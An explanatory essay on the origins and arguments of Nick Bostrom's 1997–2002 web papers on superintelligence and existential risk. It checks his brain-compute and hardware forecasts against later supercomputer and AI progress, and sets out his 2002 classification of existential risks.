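# Nick Bostrom's early online papers on superintelligence and existential risk, 1997–2002

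## Bostrom, the mailing lists and the disputed origin of the papers

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached a wide public. He had already written about its subject in papers he put on the web between 1997 and 2002, first as a doctoral student in London and then as a lecturer at Yale. Two definitions are central to these papers. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential.

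People disagree about where these papers came from. Bostrom trained as a philosopher and worked in philosophy departments. He also took part in long-running email discussions among transhumanists, who hold that we may and should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human bodies, minds and lifespans. Some people trace the papers to those discussions, which they associate with the San Francisco Bay Area. Others trace them to academic philosophy.

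### Bostrom from 1996 to 2002

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom's first degree, at Göteborg, covered philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. He took a master's degree in philosophy and physics at Stockholm, then spent 1996 at King's College London, where he studied astrophysics and general relativity and wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience, the study of how brains compute. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, and after writing that thesis Bostrom did not need a mailing list to learn figures such as the number of synapses per neuron.

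Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000. Resonance Publications' *Nick Bostrom* (2000), a short profile, describes him as completing his doctorate there. From 2000 to 2002 he lectured at Yale, in the philosophy department and the university's institution for social and policy studies. He joined Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2003 and became founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

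The familiar label "Oxford philosopher" is wrong for the years in which Bostrom wrote these papers. The mistake is easy to make because the copies of "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and *Existential Risks* on his own site now have "Oxford University" under his name. But version 1.1 of the superintelligence paper, from December 1997, has the address of the LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method, and the journal text of the existential-risks paper has a Yale address with a New Haven postcode. A note in the Oxford repository's record of *Existential Risks* also places him in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared. The Oxford headings must have been added to the site later. Bostrom was still adding postscripts to the 1997 paper there in 2005 and 2008.

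### The mailing lists

A mailing list in the 1990s was a group conversation by email. A subscriber wrote to a single address, and a program sent a copy to everyone else on the list. Replies went out the same way. Some lists kept archives, so we can still tell to the minute when someone made a remark in 1998.

In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, Timothy May (1996) described three kinds of mailing list: busy, quarrelsome ones that resembled a crowded bar, dying ones that resembled a bar empty except for a few drunks, and working lists where people got a project done. May was writing to the Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography and privacy, but he had also been a very active member of the Extropians list, the main email meeting place for transhumanists in the 1990s.

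The Extropians mailing list belonged to the Extropy Institute. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the institute in 1992. The word "extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In his version of transhumanism, More valued boundless expansion, self-transformation and, at first, a libertarian politics of spontaneous order. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps more important than the institute's conferences, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He named Robin Hanson (later well known as an economist), Hal Finney, Alexander Chislenko and Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden) among the more thoughtful regulars of the scene. Bostrom took part in the history he describes, so his judgements of who and what mattered are those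 of an insider.

Traffic on the list rose and fell sharply. May recalled that for most of 1993 it carried more messages a day than the Cypherpunks list, and that its managers tried rating posters and rationing their posts. May and another prominent member had left by early 1994. Later that spring, Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on the list's own count of 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June. By January 1996, May had heard second-hand that the Extropians list was down to less than one message a day.

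The list evidently recovered. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a post announcing a searchable copy of the old archive, puts its contents at about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day. By 1998 there were enough messages for More to divide the readership. His notice *META: Extropians list to become two lists* told subscribers that they would stay on an open list by default, while paid-up members of the institute could join a second, select one. In June 1999, when another subscriber feared that the early messages had been lost, More replied in *Re: Nextropians* that he had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

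The institute was not in the Bay Area. When The Observer (1995) sent a reporter to meet the Extropians, they met in an apartment in Culver City, in greater Los Angeles. The group's prime mover was More, who was born and brought up in Bristol. In his 1998 notice about the two lists, More gave a Los Angeles telephone number and said he was about to "head north" to a Foresight Institute meeting. The subscribers were more scattered. In the 1994 count, More contributed the most by volume, from a University of Southern California address, and others in the top ten wrote from accounts at the WELL (a San Francisco online service), Carnegie Mellon, Boston University and a British internet provider. That count covers one quiet week, and an email account is only a rough guide to where its owner lives. Even so, evidence that the list was influential is not automatically evidence that the Bay Area was.

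Other transhumanist lists grew up around this one. The Singularitarians list, for people interested in the prospect of runaway machine intelligence, was due to open on 11 April 1999. The owner would approve each subscription, according to the launch notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, which was posted to the Extropians list. With several lists running, a conversation could start on one and continue on another, or in private email, which would not be archived.

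### Two organizations

In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom later wrote that they wanted a general organization for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. In *Announcement*, posted to the Extropians list on 2 February, Bostrom (1998) had put the aim more bluntly, as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association was to publish a *Journal of Transhumanism* and organize conferences, and its mission statement covered the risks of the new technologies as well as their benefits.

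The association also produced a long set of questions and answers on transhumanism. Bostrom wrote it, several others contributed ideas and whole parts, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. One draft entry, on superintelligence, survives in the archive. Bostrom posted it to the Extropians list in August 1998 as *FAQ: superintelligence*, with his LSE signature. *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) presented the movement as a new way of thinking about the future that drops the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant. In the opening, Bostrom credited it to leading computer scientists, neuroscientists and nanotechnologists, and did not mention lists or philosophers.

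The Foresight Institute is the real Bay Area connection. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986, the year Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* introduced the public to molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. They wanted to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use. Foresight was based in Palo Alto, and people from the mailing lists travelled to its gatherings there. Bostrom presented his ideas on existential risk at one of them in April 2001. Soon afterwards, in a notice on Foresight's website titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he described the written paper as a "beefed-up" version of that talk, asked for comments and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

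### The writings

Four papers make up the core of the group. In "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997), Bostrom urged philosophers to take up forecasting, arguing that technological change had made many empirical questions urgent and that some old philosophical problems bear on them. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" followed eight months later and estimates when computers might match the human brain and what would happen next. In "When Machines Outsmart Humans" (2000), Bostrom argued more briefly that human-level machine intelligence could arrive within fifty years. "Existential Risks" classifies the ways humanity might die out or lose its future.

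| Paper | Earliest dated text | Later changes and print | Bostrom's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Predictions from Philosophy?" | 9 April 1997 | Changed 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998 | LSE |
| "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | 10 December 1997 (version 1.1) | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998; revised 25 October 1998; second postscript 28 August 2000 | LSE |
| "When Machines Outsmart Humans" | 2000 | *Futures*, 2003, with replies by critics | LSE, then Yale |
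| "Existential Risks" | 2001, after the April talk | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 1 March 2002 | Yale |

Bostrom kept revising these texts after he had put them online, so the copy a reader finds today may contain sentences he wrote a year or more after the date at the top. In version 1.1, for example, the definition of superintelligence ends with the statement that it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In the revised text, Bostrom also leaves open whether it would be conscious, and he excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. He made those additions after 10 December 1997, when he had had ten months or more to hear objections, so we need the 1997 draft to know what he thought that year.

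Print dates mislead in the opposite direction. "When Machines Outsmart Humans" appeared in *Futures* about three years after its copyright date, so a 2001 mailing-list message on the same theme could look like a forerunner of the paper when it was a response to it.

### Three possible origins

The papers may have come out of list discussion or academic philosophy, or different parts may have different origins. In an interview in the Roots of Progress newsletter, More said that many ideas now thought prophetic were under discussion on the Extropy Institute's list from the early 1990s, which gives the first account some initial support. The second has some support too, because Bostrom was publishing on probability and human extinction in philosophy journals while he wrote the web papers. To decide between these accounts, we have to ask what evidence we would expect if each were true.

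If the ideas came from the mailing lists, they should appear in the archives before April 1997 for "Predictions from Philosophy?", before December 1997 for the superintelligence paper, and before April 2001 for the talk on existential risk. Later posts are evidence of how readers received the papers. We would also expect Bostrom to have posted drafts and changed them after objections from the list, thanked list regulars, and cited essays that list members put on their own web pages. The strongest evidence would be an argument from the list that reappears in a paper with the same numbers or examples. A shared theme is much weaker evidence, because anyone could have arrived at it without the lists by reading Drexler, who had written about the dangers of nanotechnology in 1986, or the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years in a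 1993 paper.

If the ideas came from academic philosophy, their earliest versions should appear in philosophers' books and journals, or in Bostrom's own doctoral work. He should cite mostly that literature and thank supervisors and colleagues. He would still appear often in the mailing list archives, but he would be presenting arguments he had already worked out, defending them and perhaps refining them a little, with the list members as his audience.

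If the papers had a mixed origin, we should be able to trace different parts of each one to different sources. For example, a disaster scenario might come from Foresight, a piece of probability reasoning from the philosophers, and an estimate of brain power from a roboticist who belonged to neither group. This explanation leaves room for neuroscience and engineering, which the other two tend to leave out. But it is suspiciously hard to refute, because nearly every paper has more than one source. It is worth holding only if we can say which part came from where and confirm it with the drafts, citations and archives.

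None of these kinds of evidence is conclusive. The people acknowledged in a paper may have commented on a draft without having supplied the idea. A citation can also be ambiguous. "Predictions from Philosophy?" draws on an essay by Hanson, a list regular, about why we see no signs of alien civilizations, but the essay was public and Bostrom could have found it without reading the list. An argument's absence from the archives is weaker evidence still, given the private emails, the side lists and the early years that More had in his own files. A dated message that contains a specific argument is much stronger evidence, whichever answer it favours.

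## The argument of "How Long Before Superintelligence?"

In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", Bostrom makes a case for expecting machines far smarter than people within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. In the October 1998 revision, he first estimates how much computing the human brain does and when the fastest computers will match it. He then argues that neuroscience will show programmers how to write the software, that a machine at the human level will soon lead to one well above it, and that people will want to build both. Most of the argument is neuroscience, computer engineering and arithmetic, with very little philosophy, so we can check a good part of it against what has happened since.

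### The brain's computing power

The unit is operations per second, or ops, and a trillion ops (10^12) is one Tops. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, pass pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. Bostrom assumed about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second across every synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

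Bostrom rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17 ops. The rounding hardly matters in an estimate this rough, though it makes his dates harder to follow. Strictly, the product is a number of bits per second, so he was counting one operation per bit. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

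His lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot-vision programs that find edges in an image. Moravec used the computing power those programs needed to work out a figure for one neuron, then multiplied it by the number of neurons in the brain to get 10^14 ops. That is 1,000 ops per neuron, compared with 2.5 million in Bostrom's own calculation. Bostrom thought the retina was a fair sample. Edge detection is a simple, low-level task, so evolution has probably removed more of the waste there than in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the high-level work. If so, 1,000 ops per neuron would be generous for the rest of the brain.

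Bostrom's range has held up better than the numbers behind it. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and arrived at 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point), with 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. He thought a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, where Bostrom had assumed 100. With that correction, Bostrom's product falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, most of the way down to Moravec's figure. Carlsmith's upper end stayed at 10^17 because he allowed up to 100 operations for each signal at a synapse, where Bostrom had allowed five.

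Carlsmith also found problems with the retina method. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Moravec estimated that the retina alone performs 10^9 calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the retina's output to the brain seem to need 10^13 to 10^14, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith put little weight on these numbers, and he thought it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21. Still, the higher estimates make Bostrom's claim that the true value "cannot be much higher" than 10^17 look too strong.

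The firing rate also affects whether memory can be ignored. Bostrom set memory aside because computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse that passes 100 signals a second probably stores only about one byte. Speed would therefore be the limiting factor. If synapses passed one signal a second or fewer, the brain would need roughly as many bytes of memory as operations per second, and he could not have ignored memory so easily.

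### When computers would catch up

Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. Bostrom used it more loosely to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months, and he noted that recent data suggested 12 months. He started from the fastest computer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 Tops (trillion operations per second).

That machine was almost certainly ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their measured speed on a standard test, and was the first computer to pass a trillion floating-point operations per second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. The June 1997 TOP500 entry lists a measured speed of 1.068 Tops and a theoretical peak of 1.453. By November, after an expansion, these had risen to 1.338 and 1.830, according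 to TOP500's *ASCI Red*. Bostrom's starting figure of 1.5 Tops is closest to the June peak and somewhat above any speed the machine had then achieved on the test.

To find how many doublings separate 1.5 Tops from a target, we divide the target by 1.5 × 10^12 and take the logarithm to base 2. Counting from December 1997 gives these dates:

| Target (ops) | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each |
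|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14, Moravec's figure | 6.06 | January 2004 | January 2007 |
| 10^17, Bostrom's figure as printed | 16.02 | December 2013 | December 2021 |
| 2.5 × 10^17, the full product | 17.35 | April 2015 | December 2023 |

Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for Moravec's figure and "about 2015 or 2024" for his own. The dates for his own figure match, to the nearest year, the full product of 2.5 × 10^17 but not the printed 10^17, so he evidently calculated with the full product and rounded only when he wrote the number down. His 2008 is still a year later than this calculation gives. All four dates fit if he counted whole doublings, seven to pass Moravec's figure and eighteen to pass his own.

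Because the forecast assumes that computing power keeps doubling, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes it little. Bostrom pointed out in a note that if his estimate were ten times too low, the upper date would move by only three to five years. The doubling time matters much more, since the choice between 12 and 18 months moves the upper date by nine years. He did not trust Moore's law beyond about 2012, and he expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit around 2007. But the trend had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he listed possible successors, including extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer circuits, stacked layers and large numbers of processors working in parallel.

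Supercomputers reached the speeds discussed in Bostrom's paper on time. IBM's BlueGene/L had passed Moravec's figure by June 2005, with 136.8 Tops according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10^17 with 1.223 × 10^17 in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure two years later, with 4.155 × 10^17 according to TOP500 (2020). These results count floating-point operations, which Bostrom also treated as equivalent to ops in his later updates. From November 1997 to June 2020, the top measured speed doubled about every 15 months, halfway between his two assumptions.

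Growth at the top of the list has since slowed. The Chinese machine LineShine took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) with 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about five times Fugaku's speed six years earlier, a doubling time of about 30 months. LineShine was still first in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and by then 27 machines could do 10^17 or more.

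The Top500 list no longer shows where most of the hardware is, so its lull doesn't necessarily mean the end of the trend that Bostrom had warned about. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the lull to AI companies buying up the best chips and much of the memory. It also cites a count by the research company Epoch AI, in which the largest known AI data centers together have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. If each of these does only 10^14 operations a second, the figure Carlsmith gives for an older Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, the total is about 1.6 × 10^21 operations a second, or more than 6,000 brains by Bostrom's higher estimate.

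### Software copied from the brain

The most prominent attempt to program intelligence by hand was CYC, a huge store of facts and rules that a team had been typing in for over a decade. Bostrom doubted that CYC would persuade a sceptic. He wanted a machine that learned as a child does, through contact with adults and objects, and he thought the way to build one was to find out how the brain learns. The machine would need fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and plenty of sensory input, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply.

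Backpropagation, the learning rule in common use, compares a neural network's output with the correct answer, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly. Bostrom objected that the brain does not learn this way, that someone has to supply a detailed error for every output neuron, and that the method works well only in networks of up to a few thousand neurons because training time rises steeply with size. He thought Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together, was more realistic and perhaps easier to scale up. He admitted that nobody had explained how it could account for all human learning. It would at least need some form of learning from reward as well, but he guessed that the brain uses very few rules, "maybe as few as two or three".

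Bostrom was more worried about the initial network. If each human ability depended on its own inborn circuit, shaped over millions of years, programmers might have to copy more detail than they could manage. He argued from evidence about the cortex that they would not. When researchers replaced the normal input to the hearing region of newborn ferrets with connections from the visual system, the region became sensitive to visual features. In other experiments, visual cortex took over work normally done by the region for touch. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex when they read Braille. Children often recover from damage to the cortex because other areas take over. The circuitry of the cortex also looks much the same across regions and species.

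Bostrom named some exceptions. People who lose the hippocampus, an older structure beneath the cortex, cannot form new memories of facts and events, and no other region compensates. Whales have larger cortices than humans but no abstract language, so size alone is not enough. Bostrom replied that a few simple changes might account for the difference, since our ancestors' brains outgrew those of other apes too quickly for evolution to have encoded much specific content in the new tissue.

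Bostrom estimated that learning enough about the brain would take fifteen years, until 2012, and called this "a wild guess". His main reasons were that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier and that its instruments were improving quickly.

Engineers made progress with backpropagation without waiting for the neuroscientists. In 2012, a network called AlexNet, trained by backpropagation, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the large language models that followed also learn this way. Language models learn by predicting the next word of existing documents, so the documents supply the correct answers needed to calculate errors. The claim that backpropagation scales badly is the clearest mistake in the paper. It is also an odd one, because Bostrom was forecasting computers tens of thousands of times faster, on which a training run that seemed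 absurdly long in 1997 might take days.

The argument from the cortex has aged better. Bostrom wanted to show that a fairly uniform network with little built-in knowledge could develop specialized abilities from experience. A language model, which has many similar layers and starts with random connections, does roughly that. In a Hacker News thread on the paper, one anonymous reader objected that brain simulation has nothing to do with the AI we have. Another replied that Bostrom had used the brain only to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. The reply is right about the hardware estimate, but it does not justify the 2012 date for the software, because that date depended on progress in neuroscience.

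### Whether weak hardware explains early failures

Bostrom argued that AI researchers had fallen badly short of the large promises they had been making since the 1960s because their computers were far too weak. He relied on Moravec's history of research budgets. In the mid-1960s, AI laboratories had access to $10 million supercomputers, but they were down to $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as fast as the budgets shrank, so for decades researchers worked with about a million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. Personal computers passed 100 million instructions per second in 1997. Bostrom concluded that the old failures were no guide to the future, because their cause was disappearing.

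But weak hardware could explain the failures without being the only obstacle, and nobody could be sure what else was missing until the hardware improved. When it did improve, not much happened for years. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure by June 2005, and that October Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

Carlsmith's distinction between running a system and training it helps to explain the delay. Training takes much more computing because it means running the system an enormous number of times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at forecasts based on the brain. The BlueGene/L of late 2005, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2005)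 for November puts at 280.6 Tops, would have needed more than eleven years at full speed to perform that many operations. Fugaku would have needed less than three days. Hardware was therefore holding AI back, and it continued to do so after 2005. Bostrom's threshold was too low because he counted the operations a brain performs in a second and left out the computing needed for training.

Progress has also come from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch AI's estimate that the computing available for training has grown 3.6 times a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of computing three times as effective each year. Combined, these estimates imply nearly elevenfold annual growth in effective computing, with algorithms contributing almost half on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom's calculation did not include this gradual improvement, because he treated software as a single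 discovery that would come from neuroscience.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected that once AI reached the human level, AIs would help build better AIs in a positive feedback loop. He also gave three reasons to expect further progress that do not depend on AIs being good at AI research. Faster processors would run the same program twice as fast after 18 months and eight times as fast after four and a half years. Investors would put in more money, because each improvement would be worth much more. And a skill that one machine had learned could be copied to others without repeating the training. AI companies now routinely train a model once and run thousands of copies.

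Bostrom called a human-like mind that merely runs faster a "weak superintelligence", but such a mind would not meet his own definition of superintelligence. To get from one to the other, he needs the feedback loop, and the gains from that loop might shrink. One reader in the Hacker News thread imagined an AI that finds algorithms 1% better, which lead to an AI that finds a further 0.5%, and so on. If each gain is half the last, they never add up to more than 2%. Bostrom did not say why the gains should hold steady or grow. He predicted that superintelligence would follow before long, but gave no figure.

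Measurements of the loop now exist, but they disagree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the current speedup from AI assistance at a factor of two. The lowest figures in its evidence, 1.04 to 1.2, come from a study by the testing group METR, which probably underestimated the effect because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. The highest, an average of 4, comes from an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026. Staff there estimated how much faster they code, which people can easily get wrong. Astral Codex Ten says that self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect. Even the low figures suggest that machines began speeding up the work before reaching the human level, the point at which Bostrom had expected the loop to start.

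### Demand and danger

Bostrom was confident that people would build superintelligence if they could. Each step towards it would be profitable, bringing better medicines, entertainment and relief from dull or dangerous jobs, and armed forces had their own strong reasons to pursue it. He saw no natural point at which opponents could persuade everyone to stop. Companies have since invested heavily in AI. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro.

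Bostrom mentioned danger only in the second half of this discussion and at the end of the conclusion. He thought the forces behind AI would easily overcome any resistance up to the human level. At or beyond that level, he considered strong political opposition conceivable, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy "and even to the survival" of the human species. He then asked whether programmers could arrange the motives of such machines to guarantee that they would always obey humans, or at least never harm them. He called this "a contentious topic" and did not take a side.

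Bostrom predicted that AI development would continue if policy-makers could be sure that AIs would not endanger human interests, and "might well continue anyway" if they could not. This could happen because some people would not regard the gradual replacement of biological humans by machines as a bad outcome, or because profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for what superintelligence could do might be too strong for a collective ban to succeed. In the conclusion, he wrote more firmly that without any guarantee of safety, such minds "will probably be created nevertheless".

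Bostrom raised the questions of motivation and survival in only a few sentences, as part of an argument about whether people would go ahead with building superintelligence. He did not describe how a superintelligence might harm anyone, estimate how likely this was, or suggest that anyone should work on preventing it.

### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts over ten years. In the first, dated 25 October 1998, he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million, 10 Tops computer from IBM for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He thought this matched Moore's law or slightly beat it. The machine, ASCI White, led the November list in TOP500 (2000) with a theoretical peak of 12.3 Tops and a measured speed of 4.9, so only its theoretical peak reached the 10 Tops ordered. The best measured speed had doubled about every 19 months since November 1997, slightly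 below the slower growth rate Bostrom had assumed.

On 28 August 2000, Bostrom wrote that hardware was running ahead of schedule, because IBM expected its Blue Gene computer to pass 10^15 operations per second around 2005. The first machine to do so was Roadrunner, also from IBM, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008). The same postscript more usefully suggests tracking how much computing a fixed sum, say $100 million, can buy. Fugaku is less impressive by that measure. Carlsmith puts its cost at about $1 billion, so $100 million bought roughly 4 × 10^16 operations per second, short of Bostrom's upper figure. The same money spent on $10,000 AI chips would have bought up to 10^18, not counting the cost of buildings and wiring.

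The third postscript, of 30 October 2005, records that BlueGene/L had passed Moravec's estimate. Bostrom also noted a second estimate of 10^14 ops, based on early processing in the hearing system. He contrasted this with Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great detail at 22.8 Tops. He wrote that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, roughly a hundred times his original upper figure. That total corresponds to about a million columns, or 10^10 neurons, and would be ten times larger with the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in 1997. He thought success at this level of detail would set an upper bound on the computing power needed for intelligence, since a cruder simulation might do as well.

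He also described a route that the original argument had not used. Nanotechnology might one day allow people to map a particular person's brain and emulate that person's mind on a computer, creating an upload. On fast hardware, the upload would immediately be a weak superintelligence, and people might then improve its design until it was a strong one.

In the last postscript, dated 12 March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The older text is consistent with this estimate and does not support reading the abstract as a prediction. In the older text, he had called the necessary hardware likely by 2025 but said only that success in the neuroscience within fifteen years was "not implausible".

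### The forecast in 2026

Bostrom's date of 2033 may still prove correct. The modern work closest to his method is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which drew on Carlsmith's brain estimates and added the cost of training. Cotra's central estimate for AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at about the human level, was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten now calls that date implausible and puts the current range of opinion from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress rather than the brain comparison. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. John Crox, who reviewed a later version of the model, put in the newer figures and got a date of 2030.

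Some forecasts give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the same step would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, although the group expects it to take longer because growth in computing and staff should slow.

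Recent forecasts have also erred by being too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster wrote that her mid-January prediction for 2026 of how long a software task AI could handle already looked too cautious by early March. None of this shows whether human-level AI will lead to superintelligence as quickly as Bostrom supposed. A forecast of AGI in 2030 leaves only three years for that step before his date, and the later dates in Astral Codex Ten's range put AGI itself after his date.

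## The argument of the 2002 paper on existential risks

In 1997, Bostrom wrote only a few sentences about whether superintelligence might threaten human survival. *Existential Risks* is entirely about human survival. In it, he names superintelligence as one of nineteen ways humanity might die out or lose its future, and also recommends it as one of the remedies.

### Scope and intensity

Bostrom sorted risks by two properties. Scope is how many people are at risk: one person, a group or region, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the risk affects each of them. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they want. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, and his diagram has an example in each:

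| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Besides death, Bostrom counted a life sentence or severe permanent brain damage as terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a whole people. Existential risks therefore include both extinction and outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" our potential. Because the damage must be permanent, the definition excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. These would be globally endurable in his scheme, since humanity could eventually recover, although they might be terminal for a persecuted people.

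The third property is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate people can make with the evidence they have. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because people had to act on what they knew at the time. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were a much greater existential risk. He cited a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, since it would leave humanity's long-term prospects intact.

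### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom argued that people learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics because these happened many times and the survivors adjusted. Nobody can adjust after an existential disaster, so precautions have to work the first time, and people have to pay for them before they have seen the harm. He added that our instincts and institutions developed around smaller dangers and may not respond to one that nobody has witnessed. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Every country benefits no matter who pays for it, so each is tempted to leave the spending to others. Future generations would benefit too but cannot help pay for it.

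Small asteroids hit the Earth fairly often, and Bostrom noted that astronomers can use these impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit. Most of the serious risks have no such milder version to learn from.

Bostrom also described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. This sounds callous, and the 2002 paper does little to explain it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the point better by quoting the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who ever lives.

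### Bangs

The 2002 paper divides existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names drawn from a line by T. S. Eliot and the title of a book on general relativity. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom ranks eleven bangs by how likely he thinks each is to cause extinction, though he offers the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. From most to least likely, they are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we are living in, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen, an accident with nanotechnology, something unforeseen, a physics disaster, a natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming.

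Mature nanotechnology would let people build robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Anyone who released them could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought such a replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would be a dangerous period when the replicator existed and the defence did not. Governments could not control the technology as they control nuclear weapons, because it would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Good defences might not be enough, since rival states could still enter an arms race in which each had a reason to strike first. Nobody has built such a replicator, so its place at the top of the list rests on theoretical designs.

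He was less worried about an accidental release, the "gray goo" scenario. Engineers could make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or avoid self-replication. But armies might not accept those limits, just as they had not limited nuclear physics to generating power.

Nuclear war came second even though Bostrom was unsure that it could kill everyone. He thought it was enough that nobody could rule this out, given how little was known about the effects on climate. The list also includes the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down. Future civilizations might run so many detailed simulations of people like us that most minds like ours would be simulated, and whoever ran our simulation could switch it off. He ranked this above superintelligence and engineered viruses, but his policy section has no advice on it.

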